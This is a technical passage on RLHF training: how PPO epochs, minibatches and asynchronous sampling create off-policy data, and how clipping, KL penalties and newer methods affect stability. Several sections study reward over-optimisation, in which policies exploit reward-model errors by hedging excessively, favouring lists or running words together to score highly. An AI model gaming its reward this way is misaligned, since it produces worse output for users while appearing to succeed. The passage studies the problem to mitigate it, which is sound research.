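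Even the largest of these policies is small by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 made most of the judgements, and the revised paper includes only a small human evaluation. A policy that learned to score well with both the reward model and DeepSeek-V3 would look like a success in most of these measurements, even if its responses were no better.

### Errors that a bound leaves in place

Bounding limits how much the policy gains from a high score, but it does not correct the reward model's ranking. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how that ranking deteriorates. They sorted the policy's responses by whether every token was possible under a model of the reward model's training data. They then paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy and gold reward models scored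 the same one higher.

The two agreed 75.9% of the time on familiar responses. On responses with unfamiliar tokens, which became more common as training went on, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. The centred sigmoid estimates almost the same comparison. When the reward model prefers the worse response, the sigmoid keeps that response's reward below 1 but still gives it more than 0.5.

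Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to unfamiliar tokens and leave the values of familiar ones unchanged. They object that general penalties, including limits on the maximum reward, also restrict the policy where the reward model is accurate.

Small errors among ordinary scores can also add up. In an example from *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the reward combined a correct signal for following instructions with a spurious one for hedged language, and training on it made the policy hedge excessively. When the reward model instead gave equal rewards to responses it could not meaningfully separate, the policy hedged less and settled on a sensible answer. A hard cap creates such ties only among the highest scores, so it would not stop a policy from collecting small, undeserved gains below the cap.

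## What a PPO epoch is, and why batches are reused

Bounding the reward limits how much a response can change the policy in one update. The number of PPO epochs sets how many times the policy trains on that response before the code discards it.

### One batch of 512 responses, 32 updates

Suppose a run samples 512 responses at a time, splits them into minibatches of 64, and makes four passes over them. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a formula for the number of updates, which applies to PPO generally:

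updates = (rollout batch size / minibatch size) × PPO epochs

Here that is 8 × 4 = 32.

| PPO epoch | Updates | Updates since sampling | Earlier uses of each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 0–7 | 0 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 8–15 | 1 |
| 3 | 17–24 | 16–23 | 2 |
| 4 | 25–32 | 24–31 | 3 |

Only update 1 is on-policy. Updates 2 to 8 use responses for the first time, but the policy has changed since it generated them. From update 9 on, the policy trains on responses it has already trained on.

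Even the first update is on-policy only if the training code reproduces the probabilities recorded at sampling. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout for this reason. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, so the same policy would give a token different probabilities each time it ran, and the ratios would not start at 1.

Most of the other quantities in the update stay fixed for all 32 steps. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists what the code stores at sampling: the responses, their token probabilities under the policy and the reference model, the critic's predictions, and the rewards. At each update, the code recomputes only the policy's current probabilities and the critic's current predictions.

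PPO normally includes the KL penalty in the stored reward, so the penalty reflects the policy that sampled the batch. If the policy drifts from the reference model during the 32 updates, the penalty doesn't increase until the next rollout batch. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead and recalculates it at every update.

### Three sources of off-policy data

**Smaller minibatches** create off-policy data even with one epoch, because each update changes the policy before training reaches the next minibatch. Each response is still used only once. Some code also uses gradient accumulation, which splits a minibatch into pieces that fit in memory and adds up their gradients before updating the policy, so it adds no updates.

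Repeated epochs reuse the responses as well as making them older. The earlier example of 512 responses, minibatches of 32 and two epochs also came to 32 updates, but it used each response twice instead of four times. The advantages stay fixed across epochs, so if the reward model scores a response too highly, four epochs can push the policy towards it four times because of the same mistake.

Asynchronous sampling makes responses off-policy before the first update on them. To reduce idle hardware, an asynchronous system generates responses and trains the policy at the same time on separate hardware, so the copy of the policy that generates responses lags behind the one being trained. If that copy is two rollout batches behind and each batch gets eight updates, its responses are already 16 updates old when training on them begins.

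A smaller mismatch can remain even when both copies have the same parameters. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *EPIC* that text-generation and training software implement some calculations differently. Together with asynchronous sampling, this difference prevents many current systems from training strictly on-policy.

### Importance weighting on one token

PPO uses importance weighting to correct for data sampled before the latest updates. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled, and updates have since raised that to 0.12. In 1,000 samples from the same point in a response, the old policy would write the token about 100 times and the current policy about 120 times. Counting each old occurrence 1.2 times makes the old samples represent the current policy. This weight, 0.12 / 0.10, is PPO's ratio ρ.

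Importance weighting does not limit how far the probability can move. If the advantage is positive, the weighted objective keeps rising until the token's probability reaches 1 and its ratio reaches 10. As explained earlier, ratio clipping removes that incentive above 0.12 but still lets updates reverse a change in the wrong direction. With ε at 0.2, the token contributes the following amounts to the objective:

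| Current probability | Ratio | Advantage of +1 | Advantage of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 |

If a run makes only one update per rollout batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping never applies. Lambert suggests that clipping should normally affect 5–30% of tokens and treats 0% as a warning sign, but 0% is expected in such a run.

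### What ratio clipping leaves free

The token's probability can still rise above 0.12, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. The token's own updates can also carry it past the limit, in two ways:

- The code calculates the gradient before it changes the parameters, so a step that starts at 0.115 can end at 0.13.
- Adam, the usual optimiser, follows a running average of past gradients, so it can keep raising the probability after the token's own gradient has become zero.

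Once the probability has reached 0.15, ratio clipping does nothing to bring it back, because the objective is flat there.

Small changes to individual tokens can also add up to a very large change in a response. If each token in a 200-token response has a ratio of 1.1, clipping affects none of them, but the whole response has become

1.1²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸

times as likely. This is an extreme case, since in practice some ratios are below 1 and partly cancel the others. But longer responses need much smaller changes. Over 9,000 tokens, an average increase of only 0.2% per token would make a response about 60 million times as likely.

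Li and colleagues show that the exact importance weight for a token is the product of its own ratio and the ratios of all the tokens before it. The earlier ratios are included because the current policy may be much more or less likely to generate those tokens than the policy that produced the batch. PPO uses only the token's own ratio, which is a good approximation when the policy has barely changed.

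Their method, EPIC, clips according to the cumulative product, adjusted for length. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics from automatically checked answers, with eight updates per rollout batch. EPIC averaged 39.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 28.7% for GRPO, which clips each token's ratio separately. The best of the other methods, DAPO, reached 35.5%. EPIC also sets its clipping limits differently, so the cumulative ratio may not account for the whole improvement. Among current models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip token by token, while Ling-2.6 clips whole responses, according to Li and colleagues.

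### Why PPO reuses data

The original reason for using several epochs was data efficiency. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) noted that standard policy-gradient methods make one update per sample and then need new data. They also noted that taking several steps on the same data with the standard loss is not well justified and often causes destructively large updates. They designed PPO to make reuse workable with simpler calculations than an earlier method, trust region policy optimisation.

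"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares training with and without ratio clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using three random seeds for each. Every batch contained 2,048 timesteps, and training made ten passes over it in minibatches of 64, which gave 320 updates per batch. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39, worse than a random policy, without ratio clipping or a KL penalty.

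This shows that ten epochs can work with clipping and fail badly without it. Every version in the comparison used ten epochs, so the comparison doesn't show whether ten are better than one. The tasks also allowed a fixed number of timesteps, and extra updates on the same data didn't count toward that number.

For language models, reusing a batch mainly saves computing time. The policy generates a response one token at a time, but training can process all the tokens of a finished response together. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

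Ivison and colleagues' standard run took 60 hours, with at least 57 spent generating responses and at most 3 on everything else. Training on each response for four PPO epochs instead of one would give the same number of updates from a quarter as many responses. The run would then take about 57/4 + 3 ≈ 17 hours, if repeated updates were as useful as fresh ones. But they used one epoch because they found that using more made training less stable.

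They saved a similar amount of time by generating 512 responses at once instead of 64, which uses the hardware more efficiently. They kept the minibatches at 64, so each response was still used once, but each rollout batch now gave eight updates instead of one. They compared this with two versions that sampled several responses per prompt and used larger minibatches:

| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Updates per batch | Training time (hours) | Average benchmark score |
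|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 61.4 |

Ivison and colleagues attribute the partial recovery in performance in the last row to the extra responses per prompt. That run also made half as many updates per batch as the two above it, so fresher data could also explain the improvement. The differences are small enough that noise between runs could matter too.

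To keep the larger batches stable, they recalculated the token probabilities and the critic's predictions before each minibatch. This resets every ratio to 1, so importance weighting and ratio clipping don't account for the age of the responses.

Repeated epochs also save less time when generation is faster. If 9 of the 12 hours in the second row went on generation, four epochs would save about 7 hours, compared with the 43 hours saved in the original run. Asynchronous sampling, which runs generation and training at the same time, reduces the saving further.

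### Settings from 2017 to 2026

Two early OpenAI papers on RLHF used four PPO epochs: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The 2019 paper treated each rollout batch as a single minibatch, so four epochs meant four updates. Huang and colleagues followed the 2020 setup closely when they reproduced that work in 2024, so the agreement between these papers is not independent evidence that four is the best number.

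OpenAI then used a single epoch for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions. It split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). This gave twice as many updates per batch as Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation setup, but used each response only once.

Later projects varied widely in how many updates they made per batch. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, used two epochs with two minibatches each. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) used four epochs with 16 minibatches each, or 64 updates per batch. Over the whole run, it made 10,000 updates from 80,000 responses, while InstructGPT made 4,000 updates from 256,000.

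| Source | Rollout batch | Minibatch | PPO epochs | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, robotics | 2,048 timesteps | 64 | 10 | 320 |
| Schulman and colleagues, Atari | 1,024 timesteps | 256 | 3 | 12 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarisation | 512 | 512 | 4 | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, smaller model | 512 | – | 4 | 4 or more |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 512 | 64 | 1 | 8 |
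| *AlpacaFarm* | 512 | 256 | 2 | 4 |
| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | 512 | 32 | 4 | 64 |
| Huang and colleagues | 512 | 512 | 4 | 4 |
| Ivison and colleagues, standard run | 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, baseline | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |

The Skywork run and the 2026 EPIC experiments both used automatically checked answers instead of a learned reward. Li and colleagues describe their eight updates per batch as strongly off-policy. InstructGPT also made eight, but its responses could have at most about 1,000 tokens. The responses in Li and colleagues' experiments averaged about 9,000, so small changes in token probabilities could add up over many more tokens.

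Single-epoch training is common in these recent examples but not universal. Lambert gives two to six epochs as an illustrative range for RLHF and warns that the data become too off-policy beyond about six. In his textbook, he gives a lower range of one to four gradient steps per batch, and the two ranges overlap only when each epoch has very few minibatches.

### Different meanings of "epoch"

Papers also use "epoch" for a pass over the prompt dataset. Huang and colleagues report about 8.56 epochs in this sense, because they sampled a million responses from roughly 117,000 prompts. The same table lists their four passes over each rollout batch as the number of PPO updates "per epoch", where "epoch" seems to mean one round of sampling and training. InstructGPT's training also went through the prompts about eight times, with new responses each time, but used only one PPO epoch per rollout batch.

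Ivison and colleagues avoid this confusion by writing E for passes over the prompts and e for passes over a rollout batch, which they call inner epochs. *Probing Preference Representations* is harder to interpret, as it describes each PPO step on 64 responses as "1 epoch of gradient steps and four epochs of mini-batch PPO steps". This could mean that training used each response four times, but the wording is ambiguous, and the number of updates is unclear without a minibatch size.

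## Whether repeated epochs make training unstable

There are good reasons to expect repeated epochs to destabilise PPO, but few RLHF experiments have measured the effect directly. The most detailed evidence comes from 2026 studies of maths and search tasks, where responses were out of date mainly because an older copy of the policy had written them, not because training reused them.

### What changes in later epochs

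PPO computes each advantage once, so an error in it stays the same through every epoch. Suppose each update moves the policy one unit in the right direction and adds a random error of about one unit. Four updates on fresh batches move the policy four units in the right direction, and their errors partly cancel, leaving about two units of error (the square root of four). Four updates on the same batch make the same progress but repeat the same error, which adds up to about four units, twice as much. This assumes the steps are small enough that the gradient hardly changes between epochs.

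Advantages also become outdated as the policy changes, which Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call advantage staleness in *COPC*. A token's advantage depends on the text that follows it, which the old policy wrote. For example, suppose a good step in a maths solution raises the critic's prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, but the old policy then makes a mistake that lowers it to 0, and the final reward is 0. With λ and γ at 1, the good step gets an advantage of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The current policy may be much less likely to make that mistake, but further updates on this response still make the good step less likely.

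Importance weights also spread out as the policy moves away from the version that sampled the batch. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, measure this with the normalised effective sample size:

ESS = (average of ρ)² / (average of ρ²)

ρ is PPO's probability ratio, and the averages run over the tokens in a batch. If all the ratios are equal, the ESS is 1. If half are 0.8 and half are 1.2, it is still 0.96. But if 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 11, the ESS drops to 0.55, which means the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over 55 equally weighted tokens.

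Ratio clipping limits some importance weights, but it also removes tokens from the update. Later epochs therefore depend more on the remaining tokens, including any whose probabilities have moved in the wrong direction.

The critic can overfit the batch too. With λ and γ at 1 and no KL penalty, every token in a response has the same training target, the response's final score. A batch of 512 responses therefore has at most 512 different targets, and repeated passes make them easier to memorise. This can make the next batch's advantages worse, because the critic has to estimate values for responses it hasn't seen. The current batch's advantages don't change, because PPO has already computed them.

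### The warning from Ivison and colleagues

Ivison and colleagues used a single PPO epoch because more epochs made training unstable. This is the most direct evidence of this instability from RLHF, but they don't report a training curve, a benchmark score or the number of epochs they tried, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They also saw training collapse completely in some runs of up to three epochs over the prompt dataset. This is a separate observation because the policy generates new responses each time it returns to a prompt.

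Their runs with 512 responses and eight updates per batch used each response only once but were still severely unstable at first, because the critic's loss fell too slowly for its predictions to give reliable advantages. Recalculating the critic's predictions and the token probabilities before every update fixed this.

After the fix, the responses were as old as before, and the update no longer corrected for their age. Training still became stable, which suggests that outdated predictions from the critic did more harm than outdated responses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ivison and colleagues changed the predictions and the probabilities together.

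Value-loss clipping may have contributed. Ivison and colleagues clipped the critic's loss at 0.2, measured from its stored prediction. With one update per batch, the stored prediction is refreshed for every update. With eight, it stays fixed throughout the batch, so once the critic's prediction for a token has moved 0.2 towards its target, that token's loss stops moving it until the next batch. The rewards were not normalised, and responses cut off by the length limit received a large negative reward such as −10, so some predictions may have needed to move by much more than 0.2. Recalculating the stored predictions before each update would remove this limit.

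Repeated epochs don't always make training unstable. Ziegler et al. and Huang et al. both used four epochs for summarisation, though this meant only four updates per batch.

### Two reassuring results and their limits

*Back to Basics* suggests that mildly off-policy data causes little trouble in RLHF. Ratio clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and PPO learned just as well without it. But these runs made only two updates per batch. For the Pythia models, that meant splitting 512 responses into two minibatches and using each response once.

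The amount of reuse is less clear for the Llama model, which produced the published curves without clipping. The paper lists 2,048 responses for both the rollout batch and the minibatch, "over 2 epochs". With the two updates per batch, this could mean each response was used twice, but "epochs" could also refer to passes over the prompts.

A low clipping rate is unsurprising with two updates, because every ratio is 1 at the first update and clipping can occur only at the second. An average rate below 5% could therefore mean a rate of almost 10% at the second update.

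Many tokens also have little room to become more likely. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the most likely token had an average probability of about 60% after the first token of a response. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts above 83% cannot reach the upper clipping limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. A low clipping rate therefore doesn't rule out large changes in the probability of a whole response.

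*Back to Basics* also tested a simpler method that drops the probability ratio and sets λ to 1. It beat PPO in all three comparisons, with win rates of 70.4% against 67.6% on summarisation and 52.3% against 32.0% on dialogue with the Llama model. The correction for stale data was evidently not essential at this level of reuse. But raising λ within PPO also increased the reward, so the higher λ may explain much of the improvement.

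One of the PPO-max experiments used the reference model's probability as the denominator of PPO's probability ratio throughout training, to imitate an unlimited store of old responses. The expected severe damage didn't occur, and training fluctuated only in its later stages.

This is weak evidence that reusing old responses is safe, because changing the denominator also changes the effect of ratio clipping. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.10 and earlier training has raised it to 0.15. In ordinary PPO, a newly sampled token starts with a ratio of 1, so a positive advantage can raise its probability further. In this test, the ratio is already 1.5, so clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability further. Clipping therefore discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model, as a KL penalty does. Adding a KL penalty made training even more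 stable but led to a worse final policy, which fits this explanation.

### When older samples lead to collapse

The 2026 studies used much staler data. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems with automatically checked answers. They used GRPO with its ordinary ratio clipping and no extra correction for stale data.

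Sampling was asynchronous, and the copy of the policy that wrote the responses received the latest parameters only once every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Song and colleagues combined each interval with four learning rates and recorded when the average reward dropped abruptly. Both model sizes gave the same results:

| Learning rate | New parameters every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
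|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less remained stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. This would make sense if runs collapse because the policy moves too far before the writing copy is synced with it, since more updates and larger steps both increase that distance.

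Among the runs that collapsed, the timing of the collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubled the number of updates before the collapse, while changing the interval between parameter copies made no difference. These measurements are coarse because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the copy of the model that writes responses received new parameters. With an interval of 32 updates, the earliest collapse they could record was at update 32.

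Song and colleagues ran most settings only once. They repeated the 3-billion-parameter runs at an interval of 32 with three random seeds, and the recorded collapse times were the same. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at an interval of 16. It collapsed at the three highest learning rates, after 64, 128 and 320 updates, twice as many as the Llama models took at the same rates.

A lower learning rate can make an unstable run look healthy for longer without making it stable. Some runs improved on both training and validation problems before they collapsed. The similarity between successive gradients rose before the collapse, but near the stability boundary the rise gave little warning.

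Song and colleagues recommend using a few trial runs to choose the interval and learning rate together, then checking that setting over a full training run. With an interval of 32, training remained stable for about 1,400 updates at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ and below.

If the same rule held for PPO epochs, a run already near the boundary would need a learning rate about four times lower to go from one epoch to four. The policy would then move about as far on each batch as it did with one epoch, so the extra passes would save few samples. A run far below the boundary could gain more from them.

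### Correcting outdated advantages

Song and colleagues' runs had no critic. Hu and colleagues studied stale data in PPO with one, and argue that correcting the probability ratios isn't enough if the advantages remain outdated. Their method, COPC, makes two changes:

- It removes a token from the policy update if its ratio is outside the range from 0.80 to 1.28. Unlike PPO's clipping, this applies whichever way the advantage points.
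- It gives less weight to later events that have become less likely under the current policy, and more weight to those that have become more likely. It limits these weights to the same range.

In the example of the good maths step, suppose the current policy is half as likely to make the later mistake. The exact weight for the mistake would be 0.5, but COPC's lower limit raises it to 0.80. The step's advantage becomes 0.1 − 0.80 × 0.6 = −0.38 instead of −0.5, so the unfair penalty is smaller but still there.

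Hu and colleagues tested COPC on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and on web-style search questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both tasks rewarded correct final answers, and the search task added bonuses for using search and formatting the answer correctly. Training made one update on each batch of 512, and responses could be up to 8 updates old in maths and 14 in search.

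| Method | Average maths accuracy (%) | Average search accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

Most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in the search runs, as did COPC without its advantage correction. Full COPC remained stable in those runs. It was also stable in maths when responses could be up to 64 updates old, with similar final accuracy. The correction added about 1% to the time per training step.

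The two parts of COPC need tuning together. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, allowing larger corrections to the advantages improved accuracy when the range for removing tokens was narrow, but reduced it when the range was wide. Their analysis suggests this happens because errors in the token weights multiply errors in the advantages, so the effect of one depends on the size of the other.

### Using effective sample size instead of a clip range

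P3O, a method from Fakoor and colleagues, uses the effective sample size (ESS) to adjust each update to the mismatch in its batch. It replaces the fixed clip range with a cap on every token's weight, set at the ESS, and a penalty of strength 1 − ESS for moving away from the policy that generated the responses.

If the ESS is 0.55, tokens with ratios of 1 and 11 both get a weight of 0.55, and the penalty has a strength of 0.45. When all the ratios are 1, the cap has no effect, the penalty disappears and the update is the same as GRPO's.

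In the clearest test, Fakoor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with automatically checked answers. They made one update per batch, so no responses were old. The copy that generated responses used 8-bit numbers to speed up sampling, while the copy being trained used 16-bit numbers, so their token probabilities differed slightly. GRPO's reward peaked at 0.54 at step 16 and was below 0.1 from step 27. P3O reached a similar peak and stayed above 0.49 through step 35.

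The collapse also appeared on new problems. Between steps 15 and 30, GRPO's accuracy on problems from the AMC, a US school maths competition, fell from 49.9% to 2.9%, while P3O's rose from 47.8% to 52.9%. A smaller Qwen model did not collapse with either method. Each setting had only one run, so the difference could partly reflect chance.

P3O's advantage was smaller when the responses came from older policies. In a test on school maths problems, responses could come from policies up to 10 versions behind the current one. GRPO, with an additional correction for old data, fell from a reward of 0.67 at step 3 to 0.24 at step 6. P3O fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at step 7. Both recovered, and P3O finished at 0.61 against GRPO's 0.51.

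The ESS can also miss a mismatch between the distribution that responses were sampled from and the recorded probabilities. Fakoor and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, but the recorded probabilities didn't include this change. The mismatch therefore didn't show up in the ratios, and both P3O and GRPO collapsed. The ESS also can't show whether the advantages are outdated, because it uses only the probability ratios.

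A developer could stop reusing a batch once its effective sample size fell below some threshold. Fakoor and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't give a safe threshold or a maximum number of epochs.

### From checked answers to learned rewards

Ivison and colleagues used learned reward models, as did *Back to Basics*, while the three 2026 studies used automatically checked answers. Outdated advantages and uneven weights don't depend on where the reward comes from, so they should also be problems in RLHF. The numerical limits are less likely to apply there.

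Multiplying the learning rate by the maximum age of the data, or by the number of updates between samples, gives a rough comparison:

| Experiment | Reward | Product (in millionths) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Back to Basics* | Learned | 2 | Clipping unnecessary |
| Ivison and colleagues, large batches | Learned | 8 | Unstable until they recalculated predictions and probabilities |
| Song and colleagues | Checked | Up to 2.56 | Stable |
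| Song and colleagues | Checked | 3.2 or more | Collapse |
| Hu and colleagues, search | Checked | 14 | Most methods collapsed; COPC stable |
| Hu and colleagues, maths | Checked | 64 | COPC stable |

Ivison and colleagues' corrected run and COPC both remained stable well above the level at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed. The point at which training becomes unstable therefore depends on the method and model, so a developer can't assume that the same limit applies to another RLHF run.

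Response lengths also differed. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens in the Llama runs in *Back to Basics*, while Hu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 in maths. Small changes in token probabilities add up over a response, so training on short RLHF responses may stay stable over more updates.

Training on old data also differs from training repeatedly on the same data. Hu and colleagues made one update on each batch, and Song and colleagues modelled each update as using a new sample from an older policy. Neither setup repeats the same errors the way several PPO epochs do. A direct test would keep the number of updates per batch fixed and compare one pass over many small minibatches with several passes over larger ones.

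## Whether repeated epochs increase over-optimisation

A run that stays stable through several epochs can still over-optimise its reward model. Extra epochs could move the policy faster along the usual curve of gold reward against KL divergence from the reference model, so that it passes the peak sooner. Stopping earlier deals with this problem. Extra epochs could also lower the curve itself, so that the policy gains less gold reward at the same KL, and stopping earlier does not recover that loss.

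### Repeating the same scoring errors

Repeated epochs reinforce any scoring error in the batch. The harm depends on whether the error is specific to one response or part of a pattern.

Errors specific to one response behave like random noise. In the earlier example, four updates on fresh batches gave four units of useful movement and two of random error, while four updates on the same batch gave four units of each. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so the repeated updates use 60% more KL for the same useful movement (4² + 4² = 32, compared with 4² + 2² = 20).

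After ten such rounds, the gap shrinks to 7%, because random errors from different batches partly cancel while useful progress adds up. But if each update's random error is three times as large as its useful part, the gap is still 55% after ten rounds.

Sampling fresh responses doesn't correct systematic errors in the reward model, because the same errors affect the new scores. Suppose the reward model gives an undeserved extra point to any response formatted as a list, and 20% of responses are lists. The critic predicts an average bonus of 0.2, so the bonus adds 0.8 to a list's advantage. If training raises the share of lists to 50% and the critic's prediction rises to 0.5, the bonus adds only 0.5 to the advantage of a newly sampled list. Repeated epochs keep using the stored 0.8, so the policy adopts lists faster. The same happens with features that people do prefer, so this effect speeds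 up both improvement and exploitation.

### A KL penalty that lags behind the policy

PPO code normally computes the KL penalty once, before the first epoch. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* defaults to a KL coefficient of 0.05 and four epochs with one minibatch each, so all four updates use the same stored penalty. PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo* likewise takes the scores and the token probabilities under the policy and reference models, and returns rewards that already include the penalty.

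The size of the missing penalty follows from splitting the KL into two parts:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log( π_old / π_ref ) ] + KL( π ‖ π_old )

The average is over responses from the current policy π. The stored penalty covers the first part, and importance weights approximately correct for the change in policy. The stored penalty omits the second part, so the objective lacks a penalty of β · KL( π ‖ π_old ).

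This missing term is zero at the first update and grows as the policy moves away from the version that sampled the batch. Ratio clipping also discourages that movement, so it partly replaces the missing penalty. The penalty on the next batch includes all the drift so far, so the omissions don't build up over a run.

The missing term can be tiny in short runs. Huang and colleagues, in a 2023 blog post about OpenAI's original RLHF code, measured how far the policy moved from π_old early in training with two versions of the Adam optimiser. The KL was about 0.0004 per token with one version and 0.0024 with the other. Over a 24-token response, with their initial KL coefficient of 0.15, the missing penalty would be less than 0.01 points, compared with an initial standard deviation of 1 in the scores. Longer responses and more updates per batch would make the missing penalty larger.

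With enough updates per batch, the lag can make the policy overshoot the point where the reward and the penalty balance. Suppose that point is a drift of 10 on some scale, and each update moves the policy by a tenth of the gap measured when the penalty was last calculated. Starting from zero, four updates with a stored penalty move the policy to 4.0, compared with 3.4 if the code recalculated the penalty each time. Sixteen updates move it to 16 instead of 8.1. The next batch's larger penalty then pulls it back. A policy saved just after the overshoot would be further from the reference model than the KL coefficient implies, although ratio clipping would probably prevent some of the overshoot.

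Recalculating the penalty at every update is hard to do correctly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that moving the usual log-ratio from the reward into the loss doesn't work, because on fresh samples its gradient averages zero and so adds noise without constraining the policy. The formula that GRPO normally uses in the loss was stable in the paper's experiments, but it optimises a different divergence and led to worse results than a penalty in the reward. With off-policy data, none of the placements the paper studied gives an unbiased gradient for the intended KL.

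When Shah and colleagues made four updates per batch, a penalty in the reward still worked and training remained stable. But their tasks had automatically checked answers, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty limits over-optimisation of a learned reward.

### Fewer chances to find an exploit

Repeated epochs could also reduce over-optimisation, because the policy samples fewer responses for the same number of updates, and it can't learn an exploit it never samples. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates on 512 responses each. With one epoch it samples 512,000 responses, and with four it samples 128,000 and uses each one four times. If an exploit appears once in 200,000 responses, the chance of sampling it at least once is 92% with one epoch and 47% with four.

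This advantage depends on keeping the number of updates fixed. If both runs generate 512,000 responses, they have the same chance of sampling the exploit, but the run with four epochs trains on it four times as often. The argument also matters little for common exploits, such as longer answers or more lists, because the policy doesn't need a lucky sample to produce them.

### Comparing runs at equal KL

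Comparing two runs after the same number of steps can give a misleading answer. In an invented example, one run uses one epoch and the other uses four. The second run makes four times as many updates per rollout batch, and its KL grows four times as fast. Both runs have the same gold reward at any given KL, equal to d(2 − log d), where d is the square root of the KL.

| Rollout batches | KL, one epoch | Gold reward, one epoch | KL, four epochs | Gold reward, four epochs |
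|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 4 | 2.61 |
| 400 | 4 | 2.61 | 16 | 2.45 |
| 900 | 9 | 2.70 | 36 | 1.25 |

At a KL of 4, the four-epoch run and the run with fewer epochs both have a gold reward of 2.61, so the extra epochs changed only the speed of optimisation. If they had worsened the trade-off between gold reward and KL, the four-epoch run would have had a lower gold reward at the same KL. The difference in speed explains why four epochs look better after 100 batches but seem to have caused severe over-optimisation after 900.

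Developers can also compare the KL that each run needs to reach a given gold reward. This comparison can mislead near the peak, where the curve is flat and the same gold reward occurs on both sides. On this curve, a KL of 12 also gives a gold reward of about 2.6. A run that has passed the peak can therefore look less efficient than one that hasn't reached it, even though both are on the same curve.

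*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a similar reversal when it varied the amount of PPO training before each retraining of the reward model. Short intervals looked better early in the run, but longer ones reached a higher final gold reward, and also a higher gold reward at the same KL, possibly because the critic was inaccurate just after each change of reward model.

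Variation between random seeds is another reason to look at KL. When Huang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with several seeds, two runs reached a KL of about 50 and 85. Both earned a higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together. A researcher comparing epoch settings with one seed each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the setting. Wolf and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping measurements from all seeds into ranges of KL, then plotting the mean and standard deviation of the gold reward in each range.

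### Older responses and the same curve

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared PPO runs in this way while varying the age of the responses. They used a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters to relabel the comparisons in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries, then trained a proxy reward model on the new labels. The proxy and the policy both started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

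Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the number of minibatches per rollout batch from 1 to 64. Each run made 256 updates on minibatches of 512 responses, or about 130,000 responses in total. The policy sampled new responses before every update at the lowest setting, and sampled 32,768 responses at a time, only four times per run, at the highest. The runs used one PPO epoch, so they tested the effect of training on older responses but not of training on the same responses repeatedly.

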